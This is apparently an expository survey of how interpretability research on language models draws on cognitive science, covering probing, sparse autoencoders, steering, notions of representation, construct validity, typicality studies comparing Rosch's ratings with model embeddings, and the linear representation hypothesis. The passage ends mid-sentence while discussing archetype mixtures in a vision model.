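# How interpretability research uses cognitive science and psychology

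## Background: interpretability methods and the ideas borrowed from cognitive science

Interpretability research explains the behaviour of neural networks by examining their internal computations. Today it mainly studies large language models, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers design the procedure that trains these models, but they do not choose what the models learn from it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, starts from this fact.

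Like interpretability researchers, psychologists have long studied a system that behaves intelligently and comes with no description of how it works. Cognitive science, the joint study of the mind by psychology, neuroscience, linguistics, philosophy and computer science, has developed theories and experimental designs for studying such systems. Interpretability researchers have borrowed many of these, including ideas about concepts, working memory, introspection and the global workspace, and cognitive scientists have borrowed a few results in return. Researchers can read and change every number inside a neural network and then run it again on the same text, which nobody can do with a brain.

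### How a transformer processes text

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "Dursley" may become "Durs" and "ley". It turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At every token position, each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. The network's activations are the numbers it computes for a given input.

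Two kinds of component compute the updates. Attention heads copy information from earlier token positions to the current one. A head compares a "query" vector at the current position with a "key" vector at each position so far, and the better the match, the more of that position's information it adds. The other components, multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), work on one position at a time and seem to do much of the recall of facts. In symbols, the residual stream after layer $\ell$ is

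$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention update. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores give the probabilities for the next token.

Components only add to the stream, so the stream's value at any layer is the original token vector plus everything they have added so far. Researchers can therefore remove one contribution and see how the rest changes.

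### What each method can show

Early interpretability researchers hoped to understand a network by studying its neurons one at a time. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers now look mostly for features, which are directions or other patterns in activation space that respond to some property of the input. They often call such features "concepts", although psychologists expect more of concepts, which people use to classify things, draw inferences and build new thoughts.

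A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from the activations. To look for parts of speech, researchers collect the activations for many words, label each word as a noun, a verb and so on, and fit a formula such as $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the activation and $W$ and $b$ are learned in training. If the probe then labels new words correctly, the activations contain information about part of speech that a simple formula can recover.

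Probes find only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, $h \approx Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the features and nearly all entries of $z$ are zero. Training minimises

$$\|h - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1,$$

the reconstruction error plus a penalty that pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. The idea is itself partly a loan from neuroscience. Barez and colleagues trace it to the hypothesis that brains encode information sparsely, and to work of the 1990s that decomposed natural images in this way and found a surprising match with cells in the primary visual cortex. The features arrive without names. A person or another language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label for it, and the label is a guess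 that still needs testing.

The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to an activation from a middle layer, as though the model had stopped there. This produces a ranked list of tokens, which researchers can compare across layers to see how a prediction develops. The list can mislead because middle layers may encode information in a form that does not suit the unembedding matrix. The tuned lens corrects for this with a learned adjustment at each layer. The Jacobian lens, a method from 2026, estimates how strongly an activation pushes the model towards each token later on.

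Steering, ablation and patching change the activations instead of reading them. To steer a model, researchers add a vector to its activations while it runs. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) describes a case in which researchers strengthened an SAE feature labeled "Golden Gate Bridge" and the model began to mention the bridge in reply to unrelated questions. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average over many texts, and researchers then check what the model can no longer do. Neuropsychologists reason similarly from brain damage, and they especially value double dissociations, in which one lesion impairs task A but spares task B and another does the reverse. Patching copies an activation from a run on one text into a run on another. If the second run's output changes as expected from the copied information, later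 layers use that information.

### Decodable information and information the model uses

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the property the probe was trained to find, because the probe may rely on something that merely correlates with that property. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of grammatical category. Particular words tend to belong to particular categories, so a probe can recognise the word and infer "noun" from it, even if the activations don't encode the category itself.

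A flexible enough probe can also memorise its training labels. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with a control task. Researchers train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels. If the difference is small, the accuracy on the real labels mostly reflects the probe's capacity.

Even when a model's activations encode a property, the model may fail to act on it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials on which a model had picked the wrong answer from a set of candidates. In one condition, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right answer on 74 per cent of those trials, about 37 times the chance rate. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) similarly found that, for questions about cause and effect, the activations encode the direction of causation but the model's yes-or-no answers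 do not express it.

To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers have to intervene. Amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, takes the direction $w$ that a probe relies on and subtracts it from the activation:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\,w.$$

If performance on a task drops after researchers erase information from part of a model, that information contributed to the performance. Unchanged performance is weaker evidence that the information was unused, since the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

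*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranked individual SAE features by their weight in a probe, and separately by their effect on the model's choice between "true" and "false". Ablating the features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answers substantially more often than ablating the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe.

Interventions can mislead too. Davies and Khakzar point out that an erasure may damage neighbouring information, in which case the deficit is weak evidence about the target. Rival explanations may also predict the same effect. In some experiments, removing randomised circuits did about as much harm as removing the circuit researchers had fitted to the behaviour. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend testing both necessity (whether the behaviour suffers when the candidate part is removed) and sufficiency (whether it survives when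 everything else is disabled), each with random parts of the same size for comparison.

### The meanings of "representation"

Whether a model "represents" something depends, then, on how demanding a definition one uses. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sorts the scientific uses of the word into three levels.

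In the loosest sense of "represent," an internal state represents anything it carries information about. By this definition, a heart rate represents excitement, and every layer of a network represents the input. Many machine-learning papers use the word only in this sense.

In a stricter sense of the word, a system represents information only if the information is relevant to its goals or is in a format it could use, and usually both are required. For example, the signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but only a very complicated decoder could extract it, while a linear decoder is enough later in the visual system. Linear probes test for representation in this stricter sense. So does representational similarity analysis, which compares two systems by checking whether the same pairs of items produce similar states in each.

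In the strictest usage, a state counts as a representation only if it influences what the system does. Neuroscientists say that MT, a region of the visual cortex, represents the direction of motion, in large part because intervening on it changes a monkey's judgements about moving dots. For language models, the corresponding evidence comes from steering, ablation and patching.

Baker and colleagues do not rank the three levels, and each has its uses. Problems arise when researchers have evidence for one level but make a claim about another. At a neuroscience conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues used a sticker poll to ask visitors to their poster which level they had in mind when they thought about representations and which they worked with in their publications. Some had a more demanding level in mind than the one they published on, and nobody reported the reverse. The poll is thin evidence,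 but it fits the warning of Barez and colleagues against concluding that a model uses information when a result shows only that the information is encoded.

Showing that a state has causal effects does not settle what it represents, either. Biologists have known for decades that a frog's optic tectum responds to small dark moving spots and controls the strike at prey, but the argument over whether it represents "frog food" or "small moving object" continues. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) borrow two terms for this problem. The vehicle is the internal item, such as a direction in activation space, and the content is what it stands for. Interpretability papers use "feature" for both, which hides the need for separate evidence about content. For example, steering a model with a vector labelled "fear" shows that the vehicle has effects,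 but not that its content is fear.

### Marr's levels and the "cognitive revolution"

Researchers can also ask different questions about the same system. David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision, distinguished three levels of analysis. The computational level covers the system's goal, meaning which output it should produce for which input. The level of representations and algorithms covers how the system encodes inputs and outputs and the steps it takes to get from one to the other. The level of implementation covers how physical or software parts carry out those steps.

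Davies and Khakzar use the example "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", which a language model should continue with "ley". At the computational level, the task is to continue a repeated sequence, so "A B … A" should be followed by "B". One algorithm for this finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came after it. A model that had memorised the Harry Potter novels could produce the same answer without using this algorithm. At the implementation level, the copying algorithm runs on two attention heads in different layers. One adds information about the preceding token to each position. The other, the induction head, finds the position where this information matches the current token and copies the token there. A few lines of ordinary code could implement the same algorithm.

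Davies and Khakzar use these levels to place interpretability in the history of psychology. Behaviourists, who dominated academic psychology in the 1950s, explained behaviour through stimulus and response, without reference to mental states. They could not explain how people acquire language, solve problems or hold things in working memory, and in the 1960s the "cognitive revolution" made mental representations and processes central to the field. Davies and Khakzar argue that deep learning has been in its own behaviourist period. Most research judged models by their outputs, and the popular explanation methods showed only which parts of an input had affected a particular output.

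Newer methods let researchers study Marr's middle level. Davies and Khakzar divide this work into semantic interpretation, the study of what properties a model represents, and algorithmic interpretation, the study of what operations it performs on them. They argue that without either, researchers can give only the trivial answer that the vectors are the representations and the network's run from input to output is the algorithm.

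The parallel is useful but inexact in an important way. The psychologists of the 1960s inferred inner processes from reaction times, errors and patterns of recall, without observing the brain directly. The main change was in what a theory could postulate. By that standard, a well-designed behavioural experiment on a language model is as "cognitive" as a probe. Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, defend such experiments as behavioural science. They credit prompting with the discovery of in-context learning and step-by-step reasoning, and complain that interpretability has so far largely confirmed researchers' existing hypotheses.

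Williams and colleagues also reject a sharp contrast between mechanism and behaviour, because nobody can establish what an internal part does without looking at its effect on the whole. The Dursley example supports this. If the prompt uses an invented surname, the model can't rely on its memory of the novels, so changing the prompt is enough to distinguish the two algorithms, although it doesn't identify the heads that do the copying. Davies and Khakzar themselves call the two approaches complementary, which seems right.

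### Construct validity

Anyone who proposes inner states needs a way to check whether a test measures them. Psychologists can't directly observe properties such as anxiety or working-memory capacity, which they call constructs, so they infer them from test scores. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is named after. Psychologists who follow Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's 1955 paper argue for a test's validity using several kinds of evidence. For example, an anxiety questionnaire should agree with other measures of anxiety, which is called convergent evidence. There should also be evidence that it doesn't measure depression instead, which is called discriminant evidence.

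According to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), research on language models often skips the argument for a test's validity and relies on face validity, the impression that a test looks right. For example, a model answers questions about what the characters in a story believe, and the researchers conclude that it understands minds. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls the main danger "mechanistic substitution," in which the model reaches the correct answer through a process other than the one the construct presupposes. Interpretability should help because it can examine the process, but researchers first need to validate its methods.

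Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, uses simple algebra to show why a probe's accuracy cannot establish that it measures only the intended concept. Let $T$ be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it does not, and let $N$ be 1 if the review praises the food and 0 if it does not. Compare the scores $s_1 = T$ and $s_2 = T + \alpha N$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Both are perfect by the usual measure because they rank every review that praises the service above every review that does not, but $s_2$ also changes when only the praise for the food changes.

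Real probes behave much like $s_2$. Klein trained many probes on the activations of two open models, using reviews in which the opinions on food and service agreed nine times out of ten, and compared only those whose accuracy was statistically equivalent to that of the best probe. On Qwen2.5-7B, editing only the opinion on the food shifted the "service" score by 54 to 83 per cent of the gap between the two service classes. In biographies of surgeons and nurses, swapping the person's gender shifted the occupation score by 9 to 42 per cent of the gap. When Klein removed the correlation from the training data, most of the systematic shift disappeared, so much of the problem came from how the probes had learned.

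The experiments used linear probes on two fairly small models and tested what a score tracks in the text, not what the model does with that information. To claim they have found a model's representation of fear, researchers need evidence that the direction responds to fear rather than to unpleasant content in general, and that the model uses it.

### Four questions for each case

Terms such as "working memory" and "introspection" have a large body of research on people behind them, and researchers who borrow a term rarely adopt all of that research. Four questions help to establish how much of it they have adopted.

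1. What is the human evidence? Some borrowed ideas rest on decades of replicated experiments, and others on a theory that psychologists still dispute.
2. What did the researchers carry over? It may be a word, a theory, an experimental procedure or a set of human data. A word commits them to much less than a procedure does.
3. What did they test inside the model, and with what result? A probe, an SAE label and an ablation support different claims.
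4. What did they leave out? The psychological literature may already contain a control condition or a rival theory that would change how one reads the result.

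## Human categories and typicality compared with model embeddings

In the 1970s the American psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed that people consider some members of a category better examples of it than others. In her 1975 study, 209 native English speakers rated 565 items from ten categories on a scale from 1 (best example) to 7 (worst). They rated robins and canaries as better examples of birds than penguins and emus, and chairs and sofas as better examples of furniture than clocks and vases. These ratings conflicted with the classical view, long held by psychologists, that a concept is a set of conditions met by every member of a category and nothing else, which makes every bird as much a bird as any other.

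People judge some members of a category to be better examples of it than others. Psychologists call this typicality, and it predicts behaviour even in tasks where people aren't asked to judge it. People confirm that a robin is a bird faster than that a penguin is one. They learn a new category faster from typical members. They are also more likely to conclude that all birds have an unfamiliar property if they hear that robins have it than if they hear that penguins do.

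Typicality does not prove that categories lack definitions. In 1983 Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found that people rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, although "odd number" has an exact definition. But typicality affects many tasks, which would be hard to explain if people sorted things by checking definitions.

In Rosch's prototype account, people store the properties members of a category usually have, and a penguin counts as a bird because it has enough of them. In the exemplar account, people store particular instances, such as a metal spoon and a wooden spoon, and compare new things with those. The theory account adds causal knowledge. For example, children reliably say that an animal born a skunk is still a skunk after it comes to look and behave like a cat. According to the entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers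 gradually accepted that people use all three kinds of information, and different kinds on different occasions.

The entry therefore separates a concept from the information that comes with it. The concept of a bird is a mental representation that refers to birds and can be used in deliberate thought. Prototypes, remembered birds and theories about birds are "conceptions", which a thinker can access through the concept. Sorting things into categories isn't enough for having a concept. English speakers can hear /r/ and /l/ as different categories without being able to think about /r/. Many theorists also require concepts to recombine freely, so that anyone who can think that robins fly and that lamps break can also think that lamps fly. And concepts support inference, so a person who learns that something is a whale can conclude that it is a mammal.

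### Testing language models against the human ratings

In *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021) turned two of the human tasks into tests for models such as BERT and GPT-2. In one, they gave the model "A robin is a" and recorded the probability of "bird". The Spearman correlations between these probabilities and Rosch's ratings ranged from 0.24 to 0.41, where 1 means two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. A model that only counted sequences of up to five words came close to some of the smaller neural networks, so simple word statistics explain part of the agreement.

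The other test used made-up words, measuring the probability a model assigned to "All birds can dax" after "Robins can dax". Models tend to repeat a phrase from the preceding text whatever the category, so Misra and colleagues also measured the probability of conclusions about the wrong category, such as fruit, and tested premises with their words shuffled. Together these two factors explained 43 per cent of the variance in the scores, and only a modest typicality effect remained after correcting for them. Misra and colleagues concluded that exposure to text alone does not produce human-like typicality, at least in the models of the time. Those models were tiny by current standards, and in the first test the larger ones mostly agreed better with people.

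In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) examined embeddings, the vectors that models assign to words, rather than the predictions that Misra and colleagues measured. They digitised and released ratings of 1,049 items in 34 categories from two of Rosch's studies and a 1978 study by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg. They took embeddings from more than 40 models with up to 72 billion parameters. Most were decoders, such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, which predict the next token from the preceding ones. Others were encoders, such as BERT, which process each token using the context on both sides. For comparison, they included Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word one fixed vector.

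Shani and colleagues first asked whether the embeddings fall into human categories. They took each item's vector at the input layer, before the model has processed any context, and at every later layer, with the item in a sentence such as "This is a robin." They then used the k-means algorithm to sort the vectors into as many clusters as there are human categories, assigning each vector to the cluster with the nearest average. To compare the clusters with the human categories, they used adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. The score at each model's best layer averaged about 0.55 across models. BERT-large, which has 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times larger.

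The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how closely the vector for each item, such as "robin", pointed in the same direction as the vector for its category name, such as "bird". They then correlated this measure, called cosine similarity, with the human ratings. The table gives some of the results for input-layer embeddings.

| Model | Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 |
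|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| CLIP text encoder (ViT-B/32) | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

At the layers that cluster best, the correlations are mostly even weaker, and BERT-large's fall to −0.12, 0.15 and 0.03. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models capture the boundaries of human categories but miss their internal structure.

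### What a weak correlation can mean

The low correlations show that similarity to a category name agrees poorly with human typicality ratings. Models may still have information about typicality, since there are several reasons to doubt that this similarity is a good measure of it.

Prototype theory predicts that typical members lie close to the centre of their category. The embedding of the category name may not lie there, because a word like "bird" has uses of its own and a more general meaning than "robin". The paper by Shani and colleagues is also unclear about which comparison it reports. The main text describes similarity to the category name, while the captions of the result tables describe similarity to the centre of the cluster. According to the captions, higher human scores mean less typical items. Word2Vec's positive correlations would then suggest that it ranks items backwards,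 but Shani and colleagues presumably reversed the scale before computing the correlations.

They also seem to have computed each correlation over a whole dataset rather than within categories. With all 552 items they used from Rosch's 1975 study pooled, a correlation becomes significant at about 0.083, and their tables mark 0.084 as significant but not 0.082. Pooling can hide good agreement. Suppose people rate three birds and three pieces of furniture, giving the best, middle and worst items the same ratings in both categories, and a model ranks the items within each category exactly as people do. If the model places all the birds closer to "bird" than any of the furniture is to "furniture", the pooled correlation is only 0.48, although the correlation within each category is 1. Differences between categories do matter in practice. *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena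 in Neural Models* (2023) found that word probabilities tracked typicality within nearly all categories, but that the strength of the relation depended heavily on the category.

Tokenisation is a further problem. Llama's tokeniser splits each item into 2.2 tokens on average, and Shani and colleagues average the vectors of those tokens. A model that splits "ostrich" into "ostr" and "ich", as one in the 2021 study does, has no input vector for the whole word, whereas Word2Vec has one. Shani and colleagues report that token counts do not correlate with their results, but comparing split and unsplit words within one model would be a more direct check.

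Human typicality depends on more than closeness to a category's centre. In 1985 Lawrence Barsalou compared three possible causes: an item's similarity to other members, its closeness to an ideal that serves the category's purpose, and how often people meet it as a member of the category. All three contributed to typicality ratings for ordinary categories such as birds and furniture. For categories built around a goal, such as foods to eat on a diet, ideals and frequency mattered but similarity to other members did not. The ideal diet food, for example, has no calories, which makes it an extreme case rather than an average one. Context also matters for familiar categories, since someone planning to hunt birds draws on different information from someone who wants to keep one as a pet.

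Shani and colleagues mention exemplar theory in a footnote and concede that human categorisation data may not capture the full complexity of cognition. But they cite nothing by Barsalou, and the sentence "This is a robin" gives no purpose or point of view. A low score could mean that the model lacks a graded structure, or that it has one but a single similarity score without context does not reflect it.

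There are other ways to look for it. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) defines typicality as an item's position on an axis that a network learns for a distinction between categories. The farther an item lies along the "bird" axis, the more typical a bird it is, wherever the word "bird" happens to be. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) applied a similar idea to other properties. Projected onto directions that stand for semantic scales, word vectors gave positions that correlated highly with human ratings on those scales. So embeddings can hold graded human-like information even where plain similarity between two words reveals little of it. (Nobody in these two studies scored Rosch's items this way, which would be an easy experiment with the data that Shani and colleagues released.)

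Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave Llama 3 70B descriptions of concepts, such as "Earth's natural satellite", instead of single words. Before each description, they showed the model examples of other descriptions paired with words, and they recorded its activation just before it named the concept. With 24 examples, the model produced the exact word 89 per cent of the time. Similarities between these activations had a correlation of 0.78 with human similarity ratings for pairs of words, compared with 0.46 for FastText, which gives each word a fixed vector. In a harder test, people had picked the odd one out of three pictured objects. The model's activations predicted the choice 52 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for FastText and 33 per cent for guessing.

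Xu and colleagues tested similarity between concepts, not typicality within a category, so their results don't directly contradict the low typicality correlations. But they are evidence against the broader conclusion that language models miss fine semantic distinctions. The model family that does badly on "robin" and "bird" at the input layer does well when the context prompts the model to form a concept and the researchers read the activation at the point where the concept has formed.

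Behavioural results are also consistent with a graded category structure that partly matches the human one. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) tested models on Italian categories by comparing the probabilities they assigned to sentences of the form "X is a type of Y" for two members of a category. The models picked the more typical member more often when people's responses clearly separated the two, by almost 20 per cent for the best model.

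Model size may also matter more than the embeddings suggest. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) asked five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, to rate 766 words on ten semantic dimensions and compared the pattern of ratings with that of 20 people. Larger models came closer to the human pattern, although size explained only about 16 per cent of the variation. Shani and colleagues found no effect of size on how well embeddings of English words matched human categories. Both results can be true, because a model answering a question about a word can use much more information than its embedding of that word contains.

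### Compression and meaning

The most ambitious claim in *From Tokens to Thoughts* concerns efficiency. Any system of categories trades detail for simplicity. One category for everything is very simple but tells people nothing about its members, while a separate category for each robin and each chair loses nothing and saves nothing. Shani and colleagues score this trade-off with the formula

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta \cdot \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c}\sum_{i \in c}\|e_i - \bar{e}_c\|^2,$$

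where lower is better. The first term is the information, in bits, that an item's category gives about which item it is:

$$I(X;C) = \log_2|X| - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c}|c|\log_2|c|.$$

Here $|X|$ is the number of items and $|c|$ the number in category $c$. This term is 0 if all the items are in one category and rises as the categories get smaller. The second term, which Shani and colleagues call distortion, is the average squared distance between an item's embedding $e_i$ and the centre $\bar{e}_c$ of its category. They set the weight $\beta$ to 1.

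Suppose a model's embeddings have only one dimension, with the robin at 0, the sparrow at 1, the penguin at 5 and the seal at 6. People group the first three as birds. The first term for the human categories is $2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(3\log_2 3) \approx 0.81$ bits. The centre of the birds is 2, so their squared distances are 4, 1 and 9, and the distortion is $14/4 = 3.5$, which gives $\mathcal{L} \approx 4.31$. K-means would put the penguin with the seal. This raises the first term slightly, to 1 bit, but lowers the distortion to 0.25 and $\mathcal{L}$ to 1.25.

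Shani and colleagues found that k-means clusters of the models' embeddings scored lower than the human categories at every number of clusters they tried. They conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories that preserve nuance and support flexible reasoning.

The penguin example shows why this doesn't follow. K-means minimises the distances to cluster centres, which make up the second term of $\mathcal{L}$. Rosch's ratings do not supply coordinates, so the distances for the human categories also have to come from the model's embeddings. The test therefore compares human categories with clusters fitted to the model's own space. Human categories would probably score worse even if they were perfectly efficient for the way people perceive birds and seals, so the clusters' advantage adds little to the earlier finding that they differ somewhat from human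 categories. The size of the advantage also depends on the units. Doubling every coordinate in the example quadruples the distortion but leaves the number of bits and the categories themselves unchanged.

There is direct evidence against calling human categories inefficient. In *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) found that the ways languages divide up colours are close to optimal under the information bottleneck, a method for finding categories that are as simple as possible while preserving information about something that matters, in this case the colour a speaker has in mind. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extended this approach to names for objects and animals. Shani and colleagues build on this work, but they had no equivalent of the speaker's intended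 colour for their items, so they used distance in the embedding space instead. The human categories they tested are inefficient at summarising a language model's geometry, which is not what people use them for.

Shani and colleagues also found no relation between $\mathcal{L}$ and scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, in 13 models ($r = -0.20$, $p = 0.51$). They take this as a sign that human inefficiency serves flexibility. But the comparison includes no human data, and with so few models it could easily have missed a moderate relation. Three parts of the paper remain useful: the digitised ratings, the finding that embeddings recover the broad human categories, and the warning that agreement about categories does not guarantee agreement about their members.

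### Labelled features and psychological concepts

The labels on sparse-autoencoder features, such as "references to coffee", read like the names of concepts. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested whether such labels can be trusted. They used two criteria from the philosopher Timo Freiesleben. A part of a model represents a concept if it activates on instances of the concept in the input, and if changing it changes the concept's role in the output.

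Ronge and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B and public autoencoders with about 32,000 features per layer. A layer 18 feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" did well on both criteria. It activated on "coffee" and "espresso", and on the German and Japanese versions of the text, but did not activate on "portafilter" or "ristretto". When they strengthened the feature, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Features for sadness, hypothetical statements and lists also behaved as labelled.

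Another feature, in layer 29, was labelled "references to coffee" but activated on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". Ronge and colleagues suppressed it and gave the model an unfinished sentence about five people at a funeral who "lowered the". The unmodified model wrote about a coffin, but with the feature suppressed it wrote "casket". The model could still express the same meaning with a different word, which suggests that the feature tracks a string of letters. A feature labelled as being about Morocco likewise responded to other words containing "mor", and one labelled "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" responded to the exposure of a photograph.

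Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand, so their results don't show how common such errors are. They also found that steering works best in the middle layers, and layer 29 is near the end of a 32-layer model, where one would expect more features that help to produce particular tokens. A defender of sparse autoencoders could reply that the "coff" feature is sound and only its label is wrong. Researchers at Anthropic, whose results Ronge and colleagues were replicating, have described automated labels as hypotheses. The reply is fair, but to test a label, researchers need cases where the concept appears without its usual words or the words appear without the concept.

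*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) tests how well the features that sparse autoencoders find in image models match attributes that people have annotated, such as a bird's striped belly. A concept may be split across several features, with one responding to stripes and another to bellies, so the method builds a group of features for each attribute. It picks the feature that best matches the annotation, sets aside the images that this feature accounts for, and looks for another feature to cover the rest. Groups matched the human attributes better than single features did. Klotz and colleagues also made pairs of images that differ in only one attribute and checked whether the matching features switched on or off with that attribute. Larger dictionaries of features produced better matches but tended to do worse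 on the image pairs, so some of the extra matches probably came from attributes that often occur together.

Both studies test whether features sort inputs correctly, and Ronge and colleagues also test their effects on the output. Psychologists would want further tests, some of which researchers could run with existing tools. Researchers could check whether a "bird" feature activates more strongly on robins than on penguins, and whether the order changes when the text is about hunting or pets. To test inference, they could strengthen the feature while the model processes text about an unfamiliar animal and see whether the model then predicts that the animal lays eggs, instead of merely mentioning birds more often. Recombination is harder, because the model would have to use the same feature in "the bird chased the cat" and "the cat chased the bird" and also represent which animal did the chasing.

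Even the well-behaved coffee feature has passed none of these tests. It might still be part of a concept in the encyclopedia entry's sense, a representation that gives the model access to what it has learned about coffee and stored elsewhere in the network. To show this, researchers would have to trace how later layers use the feature to retrieve facts about coffee that the text does not mention.

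## Feature directions and the geometry of similarity

Sparse autoencoders, steering vectors and linear probes all rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network stores a concept as a direction in activation space. The strength of the concept in an activation $h$ is how far $h$ extends along that direction, which is $h^\top w$ if $w$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction. The best-known early example comes from word vectors. The vector from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the vector from "king" to "queen", so adding a single "gender" vector should turn many masculine words into feminine ones.

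In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that use the phrase, nearly all from 2024 and 2025, and found that researchers often mean different things by it. In the strong version of the hypothesis, networks store every feature as a direction, while in the weak version they store some features this way. The strong version is false for at least some models. GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle, which puts Sunday next to Monday, whereas a single direction would put them at opposite ends. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because finding a feature that isn't stored as a direction doesn't show that no others are.

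Lee and colleagues want researchers to state the model, layer, feature and dataset behind every claim, and whether the model uses the information or it can only be read out. Small changes in these details can reverse a result. Researchers trained linear probes on a model trained on the board game Othello, and the probes could distinguish black pieces from white ones only 62 to 75 per cent of the time. When they relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours", accuracy reached 99 per cent.

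Sparse autoencoders have found many directions, but this is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it seems. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each type of autoencoder is built on an assumption about the shape of concepts. In the standard type, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so the autoencoder misses concepts that no flat boundary can separate from the rest.

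Another problem is that steering along one concept's direction can change other concepts. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most features responded to only one of these properties, but steering the best feature for one property often changed several others.

### Conceptual spaces

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed a different geometry in his book *Conceptual Spaces* (2000). His spaces have quality dimensions, such as temperature, weight or brightness, along which people can compare things. Some dimensions belong together, as hue, saturation and brightness do for colour. Objects are points in the space, and concepts are convex regions, meaning that the straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it. So if water counts as lukewarm at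 both 25 and 35 degrees, it must also count as lukewarm at 30.

Colour is the best-supported case. In 2010 the linguist Gerhard Jäger found that colour categories in a survey of 110 languages are approximately convex. It is less clear what the dimensions would be for concepts such as "furniture" or "democracy".

The two accounts overlap more than the terms "direction" and "region" suggest. If a concept applies to everything past some threshold along a direction, it covers a half-space, which is a convex region. "Hot" therefore fits both accounts equally well. "Lukewarm" fits the region account better, because a region can have an upper limit as well as a lower one, while a score that keeps rising along the temperature direction is highest for boiling water.

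### Mixtures of archetypes in a vision model

*Into the Rabbit Hull*, by Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), applies Gärdenfors's idea to DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. DINOv2 cuts an image into patches and processes each as a token. Fel and colleagues began with the linear hypothesis and trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 features, at most eight of them active on any token. The autoencoder accounted for more than 88 per cent of the variation in the activations, so directions described the model fairly well.

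Several findings about DINOv2 did not fit the view that features are independent directions and rarely occur together. A network can reduce interference between such features by placing them at nearly right angles, but DINOv2's features formed clusters and overlapped more than random vectors do. Three features were active across the whole dataset and encoded whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom. Some features came in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, such as one for white shirts and one for black shirts. The patches of a single image also formed a smooth, low-dimensional set, even after Fel and colleagues removed the information about position.

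None of this rules out the linear hypothesis. Features in this autoencoder cannot take negative values, so the autoencoder needs two of them to describe one axis from black to white. Fel and colleagues also acknowledge that the clusters may arise because an autoencoder devotes more features to the directions in which activations vary most. The smoothness within images is harder to attribute to the autoencoder, since they found it without using one.

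They propose the Minkowski representation hypothesis, after the mathematician Hermann Minkowski. It starts from archetypes, which are extreme points in activation space. A convex mixture of archetypes is a weighted average whose weights are zero or more and sum to 1. All the mixtures of one group of archetypes fill a shape with the archetypes at its corners. An activation is then the sum of one mixture from each of a few groups:

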